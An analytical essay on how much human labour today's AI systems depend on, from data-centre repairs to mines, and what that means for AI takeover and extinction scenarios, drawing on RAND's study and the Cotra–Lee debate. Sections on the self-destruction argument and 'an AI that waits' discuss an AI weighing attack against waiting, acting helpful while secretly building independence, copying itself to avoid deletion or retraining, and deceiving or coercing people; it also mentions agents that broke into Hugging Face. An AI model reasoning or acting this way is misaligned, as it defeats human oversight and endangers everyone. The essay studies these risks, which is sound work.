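In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, tried to list what such a system would need and estimate how difficult each item would be. His list, which he drew up partly in conversation with ChatGPT, has 21 technologies in five groups.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and copying hardware | 7 | Self-repair, manufacturing, spare parts, self-replication |
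| Managing resources | 3 | Energy supply, obtaining materials |
| Recognition and sensing | 2 | Identifying objects, detecting heat and chemicals |
| Learning and adaptation | 4 | Learning by trial and error, applying old lessons to new problems |
| Communication and cooperation | 5 | Exchanging data, judging what is ethical |

Yamakawa then asked language models to rate each technology from 1, for problems that people could solve within a few months to several years, to 5, for those that might take over a century. The models gave separate ratings for four situations: people help on site, people help from a distance, AI works alone on Earth, and AI works alone in space. Yamakawa concludes from the results that full independence without human help would probably take more than 100 years at the current level of technology, mainly because of the hardware. On-site help could shorten this to several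 decades.

He ran the exercise five times, with differing results. In four runs, the estimated difficulty rose as human help decreased. For AI working alone on Earth, two of those runs estimated a century or more for many of the technologies, while the other two estimated several decades to a century for everything except self-replication and ethics. In the fifth run, Google's Gemini model reversed the pattern and rated most of the tasks as easiest for AI alone in space, where they might take a few decades. Another Gemini run under similar conditions had followed the majority pattern.

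Yamakawa gives reasons why the reversed result might be right, such as plentiful solar energy and the lack of regulation in space. But if the same model gives opposite answers under similar conditions, its ratings are a poor basis for estimating a number of years. Yamakawa warns readers not to trust these predictions too much, though he adds that human forecasts without clear reasoning may be no better.

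There are other reasons to doubt the figure of a century. Yamakawa assigned years to the five levels only after an earlier study, by fitting them to that study's results. One of the models had no information from after September 2021, so it could not account for the rapid progress in AI since then. The ratings also include the ability to follow human ethics, which received the highest difficulty rating when no people were present to help, but a system that ran after people had gone would not need it to repair a power line.

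The list is more useful than the dates because it includes needs that are easy to overlook, such as protecting equipment from weather and animals, predicting when parts will fail and moving materials between sites. Self-replication generally ranked among the hardest items in the runs. This is consistent with the theory of closure, since a machine that copies itself has to be able to make everything it contains.

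Yamakawa also thinks the technologies will advance at different speeds. Research on learning and adaptation can speed up as computers improve, and an AI could use its own discoveries in later work. Hardware research depends on physical experiments, which a faster processor does not directly shorten. To test whether a new bearing lasts ten years, an AI could simulate the wear or run the bearing under extra load, but it would then have to judge how well the simulation or test matched ten years of ordinary use.

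## How much human work do today's AI systems depend on?

People do most of the physical jobs on Yamakawa's list, and many of these jobs have no direct connection with AI. A driver who delivers coal to a power station helps keep AI models running, and so does a miner who digs the copper for their cables. The table traces what one model depends on, from the building that houses it down to the mines. The last column gives rough, untested estimates of how soon the model would be affected if everyone at that layer stopped work while the other layers carried on.

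| Layer | What people do | What runs automatically | When a stoppage would affect the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Replace failed parts and investigate obscure faults | Finding faults and moving work to healthy servers | Capacity shrinks over months |
| Power and cooling | Supply fuel, repair lines, fix pumps and leaks | Matching supply to demand, holding the temperature steady | Hours to weeks |
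| Network | Mend fibre and replace modules | Fixing common faults in software | Days to months |
| Chip factories | Repair and adjust the machines | Most routine production steps | Years, as the old chips fail |
| Materials and mines | Handle irregular jobs at each site | Some digging, hauling and processing | Years, once stocks run out |
| Transport | Drive, load, unload and repair vehicles | Some driving and sorting | Days for fuel, months for spare parts |

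A chip factory might stop the day its staff left, but the model would keep running on the chips it already had. A power cut would stop the model once the data centre's backup supply ran out.

### Failures inside the data centre

Data centres employ few people for their size. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites a Data Centre Geeks analysis that found AI data centres typically employ 15 to 300 workers, with one permanent job for every US$33 million invested in a large, efficient site. Meta expects its US$50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana to create 7,500 jobs during construction and 1,000 permanent ones. For a planned site in Queensland, the same ratio gives about 700 jobs, while the project's backers promise 1,400 operational jobs. Developers have a reason to promise many jobs, so the actual number may be closer to 700.

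Much of the technical work consists of dealing with failures. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of that training, about one every three hours, and attributes about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest.

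Bigger clusters fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Meta job with 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. In ordinary training, all the GPUs work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. Restarting it took up to 10 minutes. Meta's new method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the others continue, which raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 percent.

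Companies count failures differently, so their figures are hard to compare. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, detected more than 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, yet spent 97 percent of the time on useful training. ByteDance's failure rate per GPU was roughly 100 times the rate of interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, but many of its failures were probably small ones that Meta would not have counted.

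The automation in these clusters works around broken hardware but does not repair it. Software moves a faulty server's work to a spare, and a person later replaces the broken part. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes that replacing failed hardware takes three to five days, and calls this "perhaps on the low-side" for parts in high demand. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of GPU errors on a research computer and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to absorb failures.

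People also have to investigate some faults. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines that were producing bad numbers, in some cases without any error message. The investigations took between several hours and several days.

A hall without technicians would therefore lose capacity gradually. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, with many cases needing repair by the supplier. Suppose that each failure removes one server for good. The share of servers still working after a given number of months is then:

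at 2 percent a month: 0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50

at 5 percent a month: 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

Half the servers would be gone after about 34 months at the lower rate and 13 or 14 months at the higher one. Both are much shorter than the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives for the life of a GPU. The calculation overstates the losses by ignoring that some faults disable only part of a server, but understates them by assuming that power and cooling never fail.

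Hardware failures would disrupt a model that only answers questions less than one in training. Each copy needs far fewer chips than a training run, so a broken server might remove one copy and leave thousands running. In a comment on AI Impacts' post, a reader complains that the post overstates an AI's difficulties by overlooking partial remedies. Two such remedies would be running fewer copies and running the chips more slowly to keep them cooler. These would keep the system running longer, though the number of working chips would still fall.

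Leaving servers alone might even make them last longer. In 2018, Microsoft's *Project Natick* team sank a sealed data centre off the Scottish coast and left it there for two years. Eight of its 864 servers failed, according to ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*. Microsoft says this was one-eighth the failure rate of a comparison group on land. The team had suspected that oxygen, humidity, temperature changes and technicians bumping into equipment while replacing parts all contribute to failures on land.

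The comparison may not have been fair. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* includes the objection that the two groups may have differed in hardware, workload and built-in backups. Natick also lost only about 0.04 percent of its servers a month. Eight times that is about 0.3 percent, still far below IBM's rate for AI clusters, so the result is a poor guide to how long a sealed hall of GPUs would last.

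Equipment in orbit would be even harder to visit. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) models how the share of equipment in service depends on the wait for repairs. With a wait of one day, 99.973 percent is available, and with a wait of 90 days, 97.53 percent. The figures fit a simple rule:

share out of service ≈ 0.1 failures per year × repair delay in years

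If 10 percent of the equipment fails each year and repairs are delayed by 90 days, about 2.5 percent (0.1 × 90/365) is out of service at any time. Slow repair therefore has little effect at this failure rate. If repairs stop altogether, failures accumulate, and half the equipment is lost after about seven years. These figures come from a model of data centres that nobody has yet built at this scale, and they depend on the assumed failure rate.

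### Robots that service data centres

Meta is testing robots on some of the technicians' work. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which relies on *WIRED* interviews with current and former Meta workers, describes trials in Iowa and Ohio. Two two-armed robots from Watney Robotics have been practising on network cables in Iowa since June 2025. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that restarts servers and ABB machines that take components out and push them back in.

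The cabling robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots, already in use at several sites, can have trouble at corners and around cables, and their cameras cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers have to move some of the robots between buildings by hand. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots cannot handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines AI companies most want to install.

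One Meta worker predicted that a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles, but Helen Oleynikova, who heads Exclaim Robotics, told *WIRED* that there was "no provable working solution" so far. The best measure would be the share of hardware faults that robots fix without anyone touching the equipment, but TechRepublic doesn't give that figure. Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year.

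Other robots in data centres inspect equipment but do not repair it. *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports that four-legged robots now guard some of the largest US sites. *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs) describes a site in Utah where such robots look for overheating power units and failing cooling systems, and alert a technician when they find a problem. An executive at Ghost Robotics, which makes one of the models, told reporters that the company aimed to help human guards, not replace them.

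Each robot also has motors, batteries and cameras that wear out. A robot makes a data centre less dependent on people only if it saves more human work than its own upkeep requires. That is easy to believe of a patrol robot that covers miles of corridor on one charge, but less clear for an arm that a technician has to supervise.

### Power, cooling and the network

The electricity grid runs largely automatically over seconds and minutes. Control loops raise a generator's output as demand rises, and relays disconnect a line when a tree falls on it. People in control rooms plan the next few hours, decide which lines to switch and direct the recovery after a fault. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had some of these staff live at its control centres to protect them from COVID-19. The precaution suggests that few people could have replaced them at short notice. It doesn't show how long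 the grid would have run with the control rooms empty, because they were kept staffed.

If everyone left, some power stations would stop when their fuel ran out. Dams and solar panels need no fuel deliveries, so they could run for longer, as long as the grid stayed stable enough to use their power. But every line that disconnected would stay disconnected until somebody cleared the fault, and the remaining lines would have to carry more power. Eventually, a storm or equipment failure that the grid would normally survive would cause a wide blackout. Restarting the grid takes careful coordination and often people on site.

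An AI could plausibly take over a power grid's control room, since most of the work there is reading screens and sending commands. It would still need people or robots to climb a pylon, cut back trees or replace a transformer. Without people, the grid might therefore run automatically for days or weeks, but repair over months would fail almost completely.

AI data centres also put unusual strain on the grid. During the Llama 3 run, tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes paused or restarted at once, and the site's power use suddenly changed by tens of megawatts. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this stretched the limits of the grid, and Meta expected the problem to continue as it trained larger models. An AI that controlled both the data centre and the grid could avoid these swings by spreading out its work.

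Cooling problems caused only two of the nearly 700 interruptions in Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs. This low rate is weak evidence about how cooling would perform without human maintenance, because the failure records come from buildings where staff clean filters, top up coolant and mend leaks before these problems stop a server.

Network repairs are also divided between software and people. In 2018, Facebook's repair software dealt with common faults in its data-centre networks and called a technician when it could not fix one, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019). Outside companies repaired the fibre between data centres without such software, and a break in the middle of the Atlantic took them much longer to repair than one in a big city. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) proposes AI agents to manage optical networks throughout their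 working life. At present, according to the paper, technicians still go out to repair fibre and replace modules. A model could keep running in a data hall with no outside connection, but it could not order parts or hire anyone.

### Chip factories, mines and transport

Chip factories are already highly automated, so further automation may reduce their staff by less than one would expect. In his debate with Cotra, Lee guessed that machines already do most of the routine tasks and that the remaining staff are there largely to fix the machines, though he said he did not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. If he is right, a factory could run without its staff only until the first fault that needed a person. That fault would probably come soon, because chipmaking involves thousands of steps and very fine tolerances.

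Some factories in other industries run for long periods with nobody needed on the production floor. The best-known example is that of FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots build other robots, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. This comes closer than almost any other factory to machines that reproduce. In the terms of the previous section, the factory is unattended hardware, but FANUC's staff maintain the production line, and other companies supply materials and components, including electronic chips.

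Cotra and Lee expect that the last bits of human work will be awkward to remove. Cotra mentioned nearly automatic factories where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee described a self-driving lorry that needs someone to unload it and a robot bolted to the floor that needs someone to bring it parts. He thinks it is often cheaper to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. On this view, a company could automate for years and still need a person at every site.

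AI systems also depend on work in remote places such as mines and forests. Lee's examples include mining, logging, replacing fibre-optic cable on telephone poles and crawling through tight spaces to connect it. Even if a model's owner fully automated its data centre and chip supply, the copper and quartz would still come from sites with their own machines, roads and repair crews. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies have less reason to automate many of these distant suppliers than to automate a chip factory. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do such jobs, so nobody would have to design a special machine for each one.

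### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even robots with perfect hands would need to know what to do. Some of that is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people have but have not written down, such as a baker's sense of when dough is ready. In a chip factory, it might be knowing that one machine needs slightly different settings from the identical machine beside it.

Lee illustrated the importance of workers' knowledge by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. He asked how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the factories, and thought it could well take decades. He said that thousands of people in Taiwan know specific things about specific machines, and that similar knowledge exists throughout the economy.

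Cotra gave two replies. First, AI systems would have learned the skills before the workers disappeared. Automating a chip worker's job is profitable, so companies would train AI on it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a reward for those that work. Second, future AIs might learn well enough to manage without the workers. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through experiments.

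The first reply depends on how strong the profit motive is. Lee asked whether a factory would run much faster without its staff, and if not, why automating their work would be hugely profitable. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can supply. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, and suggested that the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese workers' expertise might be holding up production elsewhere. That would give companies a strong reason to try to capture the expertise, but it would also make the training harder, because the expertise is hard to turn into lessons.

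The second reply does not require anyone to have automated the job in advance, but it does require time and working equipment. Trial and error in a chip factory uses up wafers, chemicals and machine parts. In Lee's example, the rest of humanity is still there to supply them. An AI that had killed everyone would have to restart the chip factories while also running the power stations, chemical plants and mines, where knowledge would also have been lost.

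Lee's figure of decades is a guess, and no industry has lost all its workers at once while keeping its machines. Attempts to build chip factories in the United States are a partial test, and they have been difficult. Collier said that people who discuss the problem often complain that there are too few workers and that their training is wrong. But American companies can hire experts from Taiwan and call their suppliers, so their experience probably understates the problem for an AI with nobody to ask.

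### Tens of millions of people, or thousands?

In the same debate, in June 2026, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Data centres can account for only a small part of that. Even 1,000 data centres with 300 workers each would employ 300,000 people, or 3 percent of 10 million. If Cotra's guess is roughly right, replacing every data-centre technician with robots would hardly change the total.

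Earlier in the debate, she had asked Lee whether a future AI civilisation might need only thousands of people. She imagined millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work and a few people doing the rest. The people would not need to be experts, because an AI could tell them what to do.

Lee thought the number would stay far higher. He argued that if an AI needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the part of the job that robots cannot. He was unsure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He also argued that if an AI needed only about 1,000 human bodies, it could probably replace them with poor robots that broke down every week, since constantly repairing that many would be manageable.

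Counting hours of work separately from places of work makes the two positions easier to compare. Suppose that 10,000 remote sites each need a person for one hour a month. That is 10,000 hours a month, which about 60 full-time workers could do if they didn't have to travel. If each worker can cover 20 sites, the system needs 500 people. If every site needs someone within an hour's reach in case of a breakdown, it may need close to 10,000. Cotra's figure is plausible if the work can wait for a visit, and Lee's if it can't.

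Better planning could reduce the number. An AI might close remote mines, stockpile their output or redesign its equipment to use materials from fewer places. Each choice has a drawback, such as lower production or the need for a larger warehouse, and a system under attack might not have time to make these changes.

Neither Cotra's figure nor Lee's is a measurement. Cotra says she does not know today's number and wants somebody to find it by mapping the whole chain of AI production. Researchers would record which tasks people do and which machines do at each layer, including TSMC's factories and the power stations. They would estimate how many workers, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions, and how many people could die without affecting that population. They could repeat the survey to see how fast the number was falling.

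The researchers would first have to decide whom to count. Suppose that AI data centres use 5 percent of a country's electricity. Counting 5 percent of its grid workers would measure AI's share of their labour, but the data centres could still lose power if the other 95 percent stopped work. The researchers would also have to choose a time period. The data centres might run for a year without miners but could lose power after the next storm without line crews, so an AI depends on far fewer people over a week than over a decade.

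Cotra wants to know the number because it affects how an AI might take power. A system that needs a million willing workers has to keep a large part of society functioning. If it needs only hundreds or thousands, she argues, a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough.

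## Does a catastrophe require machines that run without people?

If tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply. Sceptics see this dependence as protection, but it protects people from some disasters much better than from others. An AI can do great harm even if it stops running afterwards, and it might take control without killing the people it needs.

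### The self-destruction argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as if everyone on Earth dropped dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed the people it depended on would not have won.

The post considers several options for the AI. It could gamble on running the whole supply chain with skills it had not practised. Better robots would not supply those skills. It could also keep the skilled workers alive, by force or persuasion, until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI had chosen, because the workers it would need live all over the world and hold different beliefs.

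A forum post about robotic infrastructure adds a military argument. While an AI is building a base of ordinary robots, other countries can see the base and bomb it. The AI needs electricity at every moment, which people do not, and a few data centres are easier to destroy than a population. The post guesses that construction might take about a year, and it says the base would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. No calculation supports either figure, and together they are very demanding. A base that began at 1 percent of that size would have to double about every 55 days:

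365 days ÷ log₂(100) ≈ 55 days

Growth at that speed would be hard to hide, so the sceptics have good reason to doubt scenarios in which an AI has to build its base quickly and in secret.

### RAND's three scenarios

In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer's team. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that he, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. One convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis, but three failed scenarios could not prove it, since an AI might use some other method.

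The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length from the report, which lists three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people making those decisions, or an AI could take control of the weapons without permission. The RAND team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction, because too many people would survive.

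The team did not rule out extinction from engineered diseases, but could not decide whether it was likely. It thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them while its technicians were dying. The report says that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" at that stage.

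The third scenario was the mass production of gases that warm the Earth far more strongly than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The team called this a true extinction threat that might falsify its hypothesis, but said it was unclear what AI would contribute. Presumably a government or a group of companies could do the same without AI.

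From these scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. the objective of killing everyone;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice the plan;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

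The fourth requirement, survival without maintainers, fits the diseases better than the gases. In The Sociable's account, the gas scenario has only three minimum requirements: large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would go on heating the Earth after the AI had stopped. The AI would depend on people while the factories were running, but the workers would still be alive then and the grid would still be working. Vermeer's general rule is that an AI would have to take further action after society began to collapse, but if the gases left no habitable place, it is hard to see what that action would be.

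Even for the diseases, meeting the fourth requirement would not take an autonomous hardware base. The AI would have to run until it had reached the last community, which might take months or years. A stock of fuel and spare parts could in principle last that long, so the AI would not have to make its own chips. Electricity is the harder problem, since the grid might fail within days or weeks of losing its crews.

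An AI might also leave the last part to nature. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, sets the standard that a catastrophe must kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. The RAND report similarly warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. But this is an unreliable way to finish the job. Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 out of 8 billion, a disaster would have to kill 99.99995 percent of humanity:

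1 − 4,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.9999995

### When dependence does not deter

The self-destruction argument applies best to an AI that cares about the distant future and knows how much it needs people. Suppose such an AI can either attack now or wait. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that it could kill everyone now and keep itself running afterwards. Let *w* be its estimate of the chance that it would reach the same outcome by waiting. If it cares only about that outcome, it should wait whenever *w* is larger than *p*, for example when *p* is 1 percent and *w* is 30 percent.

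The AI's estimates may be wrong. If it believes *p* is 60 percent when the true figure is 1 percent, it attacks, and both sides lose. Today's agents have already made large mistakes about their own situation. Mythos 5 decided the real internet was a simulation, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face partly because of a check that did not exist. An AI able to kill everyone would presumably have better judgement, but it would still be judging skills it had never practised and could be overconfident.

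The AI might also have little to gain from waiting. If it expects its developers to delete or retrain it next month, *w* might fall to half a percent, and an attack with a 1 percent chance of success would become the better choice. The AI would probably have less drastic options, such as copying itself to other computers, so this case does not make an attack likely. But the deterrent is weakest when an AI expects its developers to delete or retrain it soon.

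An AI without long-term goals would have no reason to care about *p* or *w*. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also lack the usual motive for killing everyone. That motive comes from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different long-term goals would all find it useful to gather power and resources. The reply is reasonable for extinction, particularly as Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. It does much less to rule out smaller disasters. An agent with a goal that lasts only an afternoon might black out a city to finish a task, even if the blackout also shut down its own servers.

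A program's dependence on people also does not deter a human attacker, who needs the program only until the attack begins. The RAND report finds it plausible that a variety of human actors could carry out an attack with a novel pathogen in future, according to a passage quoted by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, in a reply to the team. Such an attacker would still have trouble reaching every isolated community, so the likely result is mass death or the collapse of essential services rather than extinction. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most dangerous gases and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would work as well against people as against an AI.

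### An AI that waits

An AI that understands it depends on people has a reason to be helpful while they build what it lacks. One commenter in the forum discussion of robotic infrastructure argues that the AI would not need secrecy. If it designed a data centre that robots could maintain, companies would gladly buy it and help with any parts the AI could not yet manage. The robot economy might then outgrow the human one and outbid it for security guards, lobbyists and land. The commenter compares this to a powerful landlord pushing out tenants, as happened when English landowners enclosed common land.

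This weakens the military argument considerably. Other countries would notice the robots but regard them as a profitable industry, and they would probably be building one too. The AI would also get the practice it lacked.

Sceptics reply that waiting also gives people time to test the AI, build rival systems and notice that something is wrong. A forum essay about the difficulty of replacing humans also argues that an AI with the goal of saving humanity is as likely to exist as one with the goal of destroying it, so some AIs would defend us. A commenter accepts this for AIs that want human deaths for their own sake, but says the more common worry is an AI that kills people as a means to something else. The essay's argument does not cover that case, because an AI with an arbitrary goal might find people in its way but has no matching reason to protect them.

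The other reply is that an AI might benefit from cooperation for a long time, since people provide buildings, electricity and repairs in exchange for useful work. The commenter answers that a hostile AI would accept the same bargain and reconsider at every step whether it still needed to. If so, people could learn little from years of helpful behaviour about what the AI would do once it could manage alone.

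Cotra argues that a model trying to take over today would have to try to make itself less dependent on people, and she suggests watching for signs of this. The test works well for unauthorised steps, such as an agent secretly renting a warehouse, but badly if companies are automating the same warehouses for profit. Cotra also thinks that AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure, perhaps in secret.

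### Living on salvage

The sceptics assume that an AI would need a working industrial economy from the start. Others argue that it could run on what humanity left behind. This idea came up in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay by Steven Byrnes. The essay is about the fear that a small team could build a system that becomes far more capable than people within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power.

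One participant in the discussion imagined that everyone dies at once, leaving one AI as clever as John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and operates two robots remotely. The robots search houses and data centres for more chips and panels so that the AI can run more copies of itself. They also build more robots from scrap. The participant thought crude robots might be good enough, because students have made fingerless ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal by remote control.

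Another participant objected that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would have no power after two weeks at most. After realising that the AI had its own solar power, the participant agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though "painfully and slowly". Many home solar systems switch themselves off during a power cut, so the robots would have to rewire them, perhaps with car batteries, but a resourceful engineer could do that.

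How far two robots could get depends on how much computing power the AI needs. Suppose a solar panel averages 70 watts over day and night, and one powerful chip and its cooling use 1,000 watts.

| Chips the AI needs | Solar panels it needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 14 |
| 8 | About 114 |
| 10,000 | About 143,000 |

Solar panels on the roofs of a few houses could power the first AI, and those on a whole street could power the second. The third would need more panels than two robots could connect before the robots wore out. In the related discussion of robotic infrastructure, a supporter of the salvage idea says some people seem to assume 10,000 chips per robot, and thinks that figure is far too high. Nobody knows how many chips a robot would need, because no AI with the necessary skills exists.

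Wear is a more general objection. A robot made from scrap would probably be less reliable and less precise than the robot that built it. Suppose that each of the first two robots builds two others before it fails, and that robots in each new generation last only 80 percent as long and therefore build only 80 percent as many. The average numbers in successive generations are:

2 → 4 → 6.4 → 8.2 → 8.4 → 6.9 → 4.5 → 2.4 → 1.0

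The population grows for four generations and then dies out. To avoid this, the AI would have to improve its workmanship faster than its materials and tools got worse. A larger starting population would give it more time to learn. One commenter points out that a single factory might contain 1,000 robots, in which case losing a few would hardly matter.

The AI would have the longest time to replace its chips. The participant who described the two robots thought that graphics chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust, whereas AI Impacts gives them five to seven years. Either way, salvaged chips would run out, and the AI would eventually have to make its own. Supporters of the salvage idea answer that human industry chose its methods for low cost, not simplicity. An AI could draw circuits with beams of electrons, which needs simpler machines than the usual method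 but is much slower. It could make up for the slowness by filling enormous warehouses with these machines. This may be physically possible, but somebody or something would have to build millions of them.

In the thought experiment, every human also disappears at once. RAND's work suggests that a real attack would probably leave survivors, who would want the same solar panels and could destroy two robots with a hammer. The possibility of salvage is a serious reply to the claim that an AI without people must stop within weeks, but it is a weak reason to think that an AI would risk an attack, since waiting for a proper base would be much safer.

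### Control without extinction

A month after RAND's report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) published *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It criticizes the team for giving no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and argues that predicting the plans of something much smarter than us is a poor basis for reassurance. It also disputes that the disease scenario requires capable robots, because an AI could hire or persuade people instead.

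The Observatory's main objection is that those who seize power rarely kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.013 percent of the population. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any speed, if that were its goal.

The example supports the claim that an attacker can take control while killing few people, but it leaves out why the German threat was believable. The German army had already invaded, and its bombers could return the next day. To make such a threat, an AI would need weapons of its own or armed people who obeyed it. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. To disempower humanity for good, an AI would have to control every country that could fight back.

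A critical commenter says that the Observatory changes the question, since RAND deliberately studied only direct methods of extinction. The commenter also asks for one concrete strategy that the team missed. The criticism is fair, because the Observatory mainly shows that RAND's question was limited and does less to show that its answer was wrong. But the limit matters to anyone who reads Vermeer's article as reassurance about AI in general. The Observatory also notes that the full report treats deception of nuclear decision-makers and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, even though neither would cause extinction.

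Cotra also separates control from extinction, since she finds it plausible that AIs could rule while people still did key physical tasks. In that case, a program that needed electricians would have a reason to keep them alive, but needing them would not stop it from giving them orders.

In a RAND exercise on how a crisis of this kind might begin, participants advised an imaginary US president about a large cyberattack. About a week later in the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies, armed forces and society, and nobody knew their motives. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that many participants thought current capabilities would be insufficient and an effective response might be nearly impossible. Their pessimism came partly from the script, in which the agents had already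 spread across many systems before anyone could act. The exercise is better evidence of how unprepared the participants felt than of how likely such a spread is.

### How much leverage would people have?

If an AI in control still needed human workers, they could refuse to work. Yamakawa, who drew up the list of 21 technologies, thinks this dependence would give people bargaining power. The AI would have to keep its workers alive and reasonably willing, and it might have to keep much of society running to support them.

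How much power this gives people depends on how many of them the AI needs. If it needs 10 million workers and 100 million people could do the jobs, it needs one in ten to cooperate, and a widespread strike could defeat it. If it needs only 1,000 workers and a million people could do the jobs, it needs one in a thousand, and it could probably find them by offering money, protection or power over others. Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of workers needed could fall, but Cotra's concern about small groups of coerced people or "willing defectors" follows from this arithmetic.

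Workers also differ in how quickly their absence would hurt, from days for the crews who keep the power on to years for miners. In a long strike, the side with larger reserves usually wins. If the AI had nine months of spare parts and controlled the payment and delivery of food, while most households had two weeks of food, the strikers would have to give in first.

People could cut the AI's power or connections, but they depend on the same networks. Vermeer finds serious problems with several technical ways to stop a rogue AI. Shutting down the internet could slow the AI and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but it would severely disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes. Damaging electronics with the pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth would have uncertain effects on the AI and could start a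 nuclear war. Switching off one known data centre is much easier than either, so an AI is easiest to stop before it has spread.

A strike also requires people to know who they are working for. A police officer who sees an arrest warrant on a screen normally makes the arrest without asking who entered it. Staff at a company run by an AI might take instructions from a human manager who relies on its advice, and might be content with their pay. Lee doubts that people would accept a society in which an AI dictated every movement through an earpiece, but they might accept ordinary jobs from an employer whose decisions came from an AI.

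Dependence on workers has not always protected them. Slaveholders relied on enslaved people for nearly all their income, yet controlled them through violence for centuries. They could do this because other people guarded and punished the enslaved on their behalf. An AI without robots would also need human guards, who would have bargaining power of their own.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose this leverage without any attack. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of those roles, institutions have less reason to serve those interests. Each step can be a sensible decision to buy a cheaper service, so people may never think of striking. This process doesn't require an AI with hostile aims. It also doesn't require machines that run without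 people, because people's bargaining power can fall a long way before the last human job disappears.

The argument is plausible about the direction of change but less certain about the outcome. People who lose their jobs may still vote, own shares in the companies that replaced them, and command the police and the army. Each of these powers could help them keep the others. But if people waited until machines could do all the work, they would have to defend their rights without the threat of a strike.

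### What each level of harm requires

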